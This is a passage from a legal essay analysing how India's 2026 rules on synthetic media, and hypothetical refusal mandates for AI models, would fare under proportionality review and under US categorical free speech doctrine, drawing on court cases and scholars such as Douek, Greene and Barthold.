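The government extended this system to AI-made content on 10 February 2026, and platforms had ten days to comply. The new rules cover "synthetically generated information", meaning audio, images or video created or altered by computer so that they seem real. They exclude routine good-faith editing, accessibility tools and text. The digital rights group SFLC.in welcomes the exemption for text in its *SFLC Initial Comments on 2026 SGI Rules*. Text remains subject to ordinary law on unlawful content.

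*India’s 2026 AI- and Content-Related Amendments to IT Rules* (2026), by the technology industry association CCIA, sets out the main duties. Platforms must label synthetic content and embed data about its origin. Large social media platforms must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and take reasonable technical steps to check the answer. Companies must use automated or other technical tools to prevent people from creating or sharing unlawful synthetic content, which includes sexual abuse material, forged documents, deceptive depictions of real people or events, and material about making explosives or weapons.

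The amendments also shortened deadlines for all content, including posts unrelated to AI. Platforms now have three hours to obey a lawful removal order, down from 36, and two hours to act on complaints about intimate images, down from 24. CCIA expects companies to remove lawful posts as a precaution. SFLC.in thinks the deadlines leave no time for human review.

SFLC.in also objects that the rules treat AI generation tools as intermediaries, a category meant for services that carry other people's content. This creates a practical problem for the government, because the main penalty is loss of safe harbour. That penalty is serious for a social media platform, but if a court decides that an image generator's output is the company's own content, the company never had safe harbour for it.

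Two petitions in the Delhi High Court now challenge the duty to use automated tools. One, from the legal news site LiveLaw, seeks the return of two Instagram videos about Supreme Court hearings, and LiveLaw (2026) reports that the court has asked for responses. In the other, an official of the opposition Congress party's youth wing alleges that Meta used Rahul Gandhi's name and photos as keywords to block posts (Jha, in *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name*). If that allegation is true, automated blocking has already restricted political speech that a careful human reviewer would probably have allowed.

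### Applying the test to these rules

| Duty | Likely ground in Article 19(2) | Main weakness | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Defamation, public order | Satire, and harmless fakes that fit no ground | Upheld |
| Removal within three hours | Depends on the content | No time to check whether an order is lawful | Uncertain |
| Preventing unlawful images and video | Decency, defamation, incitement to an offence | Mere falsehood is not a ground | Upheld in part |

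Labelling requirements have the best chance of being upheld. In *Union of India v. Motion Picture Association* (1999), the Supreme Court let the government make cinemas show educational films, reasoning that compelled speech does not violate free speech if it helps people make informed decisions. A label saying that a video is artificial fits that description better than most government films do. The final rules also dropped a proposal that labels cover at least a tenth of an image, which would have been harder to justify as necessary. But according to SFLC.in, the government proposed in March 2026 that labels stay visible throughout a video, as Hawaii's law had required.

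The three-hour deadline is harder to defend. The government can argue that a fake video may start a riot within hours, a real danger in India. That justifies speed for such videos, but the deadline also applies to orders against news reports on corruption. *Anuradha Bhasin* and the Punjab ruling suggest that judges may leave the deadline in place and add safeguards, such as notice to the user and a quick review afterwards.

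The duty to prevent deceptive depictions most resembles the fact-check rule, because a fake can deceive people without defaming anyone or threatening public order. Under Chandurkar's reasoning, the government would have to tie the duty to one of the listed grounds for restricting speech. The government could reply that these rules apply to everyone's images, whereas the fact-check unit protected only the government.

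### A refusal mandate in India

The duty to prevent unlawful content is already close to a refusal mandate for image and video tools. A law that made chatbots refuse to help with biological weapons would extend the idea to text. Parliament would probably need to pass it, because *Kamra* suggests judges may reject new speech limits that the executive adds through the IT Rules.

It is unclear how directly speech must threaten the security of the State or public order before the government can restrict it. In *S. Rangarajan v. P. Jagjivan Ram* (1989), the Supreme Court restored the certificate of a film about caste quotas that critics said would cause violence. It required the danger to be as close to the speech as "a spark in a powder keg". An answer about growing a virus is much further from any attack, since the user still needs materials, skill and months of work. A judge who applied *Rangarajan*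 strictly would strike down the mandate, but another could say that the case concerned an audience's angry reaction and that practical help with a weapon needs a different rule. The second view seems better, because by the time a biological attack is imminent, it is too late to withhold the instructions.

The rest of the test would depend on the same details as in Europe, such as researchers' access and how many harmless questions the model refuses. Courts could handle a confidential list of pathogens the way the court in *Anuradha Bhasin* handled shutdown orders. The government had to publish the orders but could argue for withholding sensitive parts, subject to court review.

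A foreign developer could not bring the free speech claim, but it could argue under Article 14, which protects everyone against arbitrary state action. Indian users could claim their right to receive information, which the Supreme Court has long recognised as part of free speech, though they would first have to learn that the law caused the refusal.

### Two High Courts and one Constitution

The Bombay and Karnataka cases both concerned rules that used the threat of losing safe harbour to get posts removed. Patel and Chandurkar worried about what officials could do with that power, while Nagaprasanna was concerned about what would happen online if they lacked it. On this reading, proportionality leaves judges so much discretion that the result depends on how much they trust the executive. A developer challenging a refusal mandate would then care more about which judge hears the case than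 about the wording of the test.

The differences between the cases support another reading. The fact-check unit let the government judge statements about itself, and it targeted falsehood, which is not a permitted ground for restricting speech. Sahyog carries notices about content that officials say is already illegal. X is a foreign company and had no Article 19 right for the court to weigh, whereas Kamra is a citizen. Even a judge who distrusted the executive could have ruled for the government in X's case on that point alone. DigiPub's appeal will be a better test because its members include Indian journalists, who can rely on Article 19.

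The second reading explains much of the gap between the two courts, but not the split within the Bombay court. Patel and Gokhale heard the same arguments about the same rule and still disagreed, largely about whether to trust a government-appointed unit. A legislature can make the outcome depend less on that trust by giving such decisions to an independent body and letting users appeal to a court, but the fact-check rule did neither.

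## Why scholars disagree on which model suits AI

The Bombay judges disagreed mostly about how far to trust the executive, and scholars who compare the two methods disagree about the same issue. Frederick Schauer, an American legal philosopher, considered its effects in two 2005 essays that made opposite predictions about free speech law.

### Schauer's two predictions

In *The Exceptional First Amendment*, Schauer suggested that the two traditions might converge. Judges tend to invent exceptions when a rigid rule gives a bad result, and to make rules that limit their own discretion when they have only an open-ended standard. Schauer thought courts outside the US might favour balancing mainly because they had decided few speech cases so far.

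In the other essay, Schauer predicted that the traditions would remain distinct. He traced US free speech law to "a culture of extreme distrust", including a fear that officials cannot accurately judge the dangers of speech. Americans also still argue about whether judges should be able to strike down laws at all. The Supreme Court hears so few cases that lower courts need rules they can apply without further help.

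Stone finds that the second prediction has held. US judges still presume content-based laws invalid, and when such a law survives, lawyers tend to treat it as a new category of less protected speech, not as a sign that strict scrutiny has softened. Canada has kept its flexible test. Stone attributes this partly to a Canadian view of judicial review as a dialogue, in which a narrow ruling on the facts lets parliament reply with a better-drafted law. Canadians also fear their government less than Americans do.

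Australia complicates this explanation. Although Australians expect a lot from the state, much as Canadians do, their judges have not consistently supported proportionality. The High Court adopted a structured version in 2015, but most of its judges now prefer an older, vaguer test, which asks whether a law is "reasonably appropriate and adapted" to a legitimate end. Stone attributes this to a belief that elected politicians should settle disputes about rights. The court has wavered because open balancing makes judges look like politicians, but clear rules would also reveal that judges had made choices about values.

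Stone compares only two countries, and focuses more on the form of the law than on its results. Valeska's study suggests that some US judges already weigh burdens under intermediate scrutiny. Still, if Stone is right, arguments about AI alone will probably not persuade US judges to change their method, because that method rests on a much older view of government.

Few of the scholars in this debate were writing about AI. Barthold and Mei were, but Barthold mainly targets limits on companion chatbots and professional advice, and Mei concentrates on pornography and political misinformation. Douek wrote about social media, and the others wrote about constitutional law in general. Their arguments therefore have to be extended to cover AI safety laws, which works better for some than for others.

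### The case for proportionality

Jamal Greene, a Columbia law professor, objects to treating rights as trumps that defeat almost any competing interest. Both sides in a dispute often have a serious claim, but a court that treats rights as trumps has to decide which side has a right, and a review in Law & Liberty explains that this decision usually determines the result. Greene would have courts recognise more rights and give each less force. Columbia Law School's *Jamal Greene Shows How Rights Go Wrong* describes his example of German abortion law, which lets women have abortions in the first trimester and gives generous support to those who continue a pregnancy. Greene credits the Constitutional Court with making the state take seriously the rights of both the woman and the fetus.

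Minnesota's nudification law raises a similar conflict between the privacy claims of people in the images and the free expression claims of users who edit their own holiday photos. Minnesota's lawyers argued that xAI had no speech interest to assert, because winning that point might have ended the First Amendment case. Under Greene's approach, they could concede the speech interest and argue instead about what matters more to the people affected, such as consent and the size of the fines.

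Jackson (2015) argues in *Constitutional Law in an Age of Proportionality* that fixed categories can also protect speech too little. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, the majority did not apply the *Brandenburg* test, under which it would have been hard to punish lessons in peaceful petitioning. A final balancing step would have required the justices to ask whether a small gain in security justified banning those lessons.

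Jackson cites a 2004 Israeli ruling on the route of the West Bank separation barrier as an example of how judges can review security measures even if they know little about security. The court let the military commander decide whether the barrier should cross the hills or the plain, but decided for itself whether the harm to local residents was proportionate. A court reviewing an AI law could likewise accept officials' finding that a model writes working exploits, and still ask whether a ban would do too much harm to the people who defend computer systems.

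Douek's *Governing Online Speech* (2021) makes the argument that carries over most directly to AI. In March 2020, Facebook banned adverts for medical face masks to stop profiteering. Its automated systems then blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for hospitals, while some scammers' adverts got through. Douek argues that both kinds of mistake are inevitable at Facebook's scale, so treating each post as a question of individual rights no longer works. Platforms and regulators have to decide what error rate is reasonable and which errors they prefer, and be open about both.

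An AI developer makes the same choice when it sets a filter. In the earlier example, a biology filter stops nine of the ten dangerous questions a model receives each day and blocks about 10,000 lawful ones, or about 1,100 for each dangerous question it stops. Suppose a stricter setting would stop all ten but block 50,000 lawful questions in total. Stopping the tenth dangerous question would then mean blocking another 40,000 lawful ones.

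If a law required the stricter setting, a judge applying the necessity step as German courts do could not reject it there, because the looser setting is less effective. Only at the balancing step could the judge find that blocking one more dangerous question does not justify blocking 40,000 lawful ones. Strict scrutiny has no such step, so the result would depend on how the judge described the state's goal. The stricter filter is necessary if the goal is to stop every dangerous question, but it goes too far if the goal is to stop most of them.

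Douek's approach is hard to apply in court, however. A platform or regulator can see the whole system, but a court is often deciding the case of one user whose question went unanswered. The judge would need the developer's error rates, which may be out of date because attackers change their wording once they learn what a filter catches.

In *Justice Breyer's Balanced Reasoning on Free Speech* (2023), Tsesis defends a form of balancing already found in US opinions. Breyer asked how seriously a law harms speech, how important its aim is, how far it achieves that aim, and whether a less restrictive law would work. He kept the strictest review for core subjects such as politics, philosophy, science and art, and wanted judges to defer more on ordinary economic regulation.

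*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) best shows the difference. Vermont had barred the sale of pharmacy records for drug marketing unless the prescriber agreed. The majority struck down the law as a content-based burden on speech, while Breyer, in dissent, considered it an ordinary commercial rule. Tsesis thinks decisions like this let companies use the First Amendment to defeat consumer protection.

Breyer's approach would help defend AB 2013's dataset summaries, which look like ordinary regulation. It gives less guidance on a duty to refuse questions about viruses, because the answers are scientific and science is one of the core subjects. Tsesis concedes that Breyer did not say definitively which considerations should weigh most.

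### The case for categorical rules

Predictability matters more to an AI developer than to most speakers. A newspaper's lawyer can check one article before it appears, but a developer has to decide how a model will answer millions of people the developer knows nothing about. Jackson accepts part of this argument. The US has many courts that can strike down laws, so judges who weigh each case separately may contradict each other. Jackson thinks categorical presumptions may be better for free speech in particular, provided courts consider proportionality when they design the categories.

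US law does not yet give AI developers much of this certainty, because courts have not settled whether a model's answers or weights are speech. A clear Supreme Court ruling would help everyone plan, but it would also set a lasting rule based on the models that existed when the case began.

Barthold applies the argument about hostile governments to AI. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use only language models free of "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Barthold thinks that order might be constitutional because it covers only models the government uses. If a similar order covered every model, he argues, a president could make chatbots say that the 2020 election was stolen, or refuse to break down crime statistics by race. He thinks conservatives and liberals should both fear giving their opponents that power. He also rejects a general duty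 of care for AI companies, because he thinks a duty of care for a product that consists of speech is a duty to censor.

This argument is strong against government control of what models say about history or politics, but weaker against a narrow ban on instructions for making a nerve agent, since a government gains little politically from hiding them. Barthold could answer that a power to restrict dangerous answers rarely stays narrow, and that officials decide what counts as dangerous.

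Mei provides evidence for that answer but reaches a different conclusion. Mei describes how the Trump administration barred the Associated Press from events over its choice of place names and began deportation proceedings against lawful immigrants for things they had written online. Mei still wants courts to rebuild free speech doctrine so that it no longer works as a general veto on regulation, but the officials Mei criticises could be among those enforcing the new rules.

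A third argument for categories is that they leave less room for judges' own preferences. James Weinstein, whom Tsesis quotes, fears that balancing would let in "ideological bias". This worry is stronger for AI safety because well-informed people disagree widely about the danger. A judge who thinks that loss of control over AI is science fiction and one who expects it within a decade could carefully apply Breyer's four questions to the same law and reach opposite results. Tsesis replies that US law already balances, for example when it allows limits on unfair trade practices and requires companies to send statements to shareholders. This is only a partial answer, since courts mostly uphold such laws without weighing the speech in each case.

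According to Jackson, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the legal scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis make a deeper objection, that the final balancing step is irrational because the two sides have no common measure. Justice Scalia once compared such balancing to asking "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". A judge weighing a student's curiosity about bird flu against a slightly lower chance of an epidemic faces this problem even with Alexy's numbers, which only express the judge's ratings.

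Jackson answers that people can rationally choose between unlike things when one side would lose a little and the other would gain a lot. That reasoning works for a five-minute identity check that prevents many break-ins, but it does not settle the harder AI cases, where users would lose a moderate amount and the benefit is speculative.

Jackson also notes that courts using proportionality can refuse to weigh some things at all. In 2006, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked passenger planes, because the state may not sacrifice innocent passengers to save others. Jackson suggests that judges could treat any attempt to suppress ideas as illegitimate from the start. That would deal with Barthold's imagined order, though it would bring back a categorical rule.

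Categories also leave judges with discretion. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Hans complains that *TikTok* lets a law stand on one acceptable motive even if the government also had an unacceptable one, so judges can choose which motive to examine. Not all of Greene's critics defend the current US method. Linden-Retek (2022), in *Neither Trumps nor Interests*, seeks an alternative to both approaches, while *Proportionality in the Age of Populism* argues that proportionality may not be the best choice for the United States.

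### Leaving AI outside speech law

Some US scholars, such as Salib, would avoid choosing between the two models by denying that AI output is speech, partly to keep safety laws from facing strict scrutiny. European governments have less need for this position because they can defend a reasonable law under Article 10 even if AI output counts as speech.

If courts excluded AI output entirely from free speech protection, users would lose the right to make the government give good reasons for restricting it. A state could ban chatbots from explaining how to organise a strike just by suggesting a conceivable purpose, such as avoiding disruption to business. Barthold adds that the state could dictate what models must say. Developers could still challenge a vague law under due process, but a clearly worded ban on strike advice would survive such a challenge.

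Few of the scholars who deny coverage accept all of this. For instance, the weak intermediate scrutiny that Atkinson and colleagues propose would give judges some basis for rejecting the ban on strike advice. But judges who ask how much a law burdens users and whether the state has a good enough reason are again weighing AI output as something of value.

### What each argument assumes

| Argument | Premise | Evidence that would weaken it |
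|---|---|---|
| Weigh both sides' interests (Greene, Jackson) | Judges can correct officials who exaggerate a danger | Courts repeatedly accept security claims that turn out to be false |
| Rule narrowly and let legislatures revise (Stone on Canada) | Technology changes quickly, and legislatures can keep up | Years pass before anyone replaces a law that a court has struck down |
| Choose between kinds of error (Douek) | Developers can measure errors in real use | Filters do much worse against attackers than in tests |
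| Defer on ordinary regulation (Tsesis) | Judges can separate business rules from limits on ideas | Companies change lawful answers to comply with supposedly technical duties |
| Keep fixed rules (Barthold, Weinstein) | Government control is a greater danger than the models' answers | A model's answers contribute to a mass-casualty attack |
| Exclude AI output (Salib) | Machine output has little value that speech law should protect | People come to rely on AI for news and political information |

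The last premise already looks weak. Barthold cites a 2025 poll in which 60 per cent of Americans, and 74 per cent of those under 30, said they used AI to find information. When the state alters a chatbot's answers, people who get their news from it lose much the same thing as newspaper readers do when the state censors their paper.

Trust in regulators can depend on the official and the task. Someone might trust government testers to measure whether a model can write exploits, but not a cabinet secretary to decide which company's model to block. That person could support proportionality for a law that an independent agency enforces and want fixed rules for orders from the executive.

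Fast technical change supports both sides. It favours case-by-case review because a category based on today's models may soon fit new ones badly. It also favours fixed rules, because a court may take three years to decide whether one filter was proportionate, by which time the developer has replaced the model several times. The ruling would then be of little use for the new model, while a fixed rule would at least still apply.

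The size of the risk also supports arguments on both sides. If one AI answer could help kill thousands of people, a method that strikes down almost every content-based law becomes very dangerous. But a government that wants to silence people gains most by claiming that the danger is enormous, as the prosecutors in *Dennis* did. Proportionality handles this problem better than simple expected-harm reasoning if judges insist on good evidence, but not much better if they defer to the government.

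### What is lost under each model

Proportionality gives developers less certainty. A company could win in one country because its scheme for giving researchers access was generous, then lose in another because judges there found the same scheme too slow. Large developers can afford to argue each case, but a small company or a volunteer who publishes open weights may withdraw.

Unpopular speakers also have less protection, because judges have to estimate what their speech is worth. In *Wingrove*, the Strasbourg court let Britain keep a video off the market to protect Christians' religious feelings. A similar court might accept a law that made chatbots refuse to write blasphemous stories, particularly if most people in the country disliked such stories. Tsakyrakis's objection is strongest here, because other people's dislike of a story shouldn't count as a reason to restrict it.

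When judges weigh a limit on AI against the harm it is meant to prevent, the loss of lawful inquiry is easiest to overlook. A student who cannot get an AI model to answer a question about bird flu can read a paper instead, so the loss will always seem minor compared with an epidemic. If judges make the same comparison for chemistry, computer security and nuclear physics, each limit may look proportionate even though together the limits block questions about a good deal of science. A court could reduce this problem by counting all the lawful questions a rule blocks, as Douek's approach suggests, but it would also have to consider the rules already in force.

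Categorical doctrine can defeat safety rules that most people would find reasonable. A state may have to leave the developer's own judgement out of a risk report, even though readers need it, because a list of test results is easier to defend in court. A government that expects to lose in court has a reason to rely on private requests and export letters, which are harder for users to challenge than a statute. Strict rules for legislation may therefore leave people with less protection in practice.

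The public also learns less under US doctrine about what is lost when a law restricts speech. In *TikTok*, the Supreme Court could uphold the law because of the data risk without addressing the fear of manipulation. A proportionality court that upheld it would normally have had to explain why the gain in security was worth the loss to TikTok's users. Even if that explanation had been wrong, voters and later judges could have challenged it.
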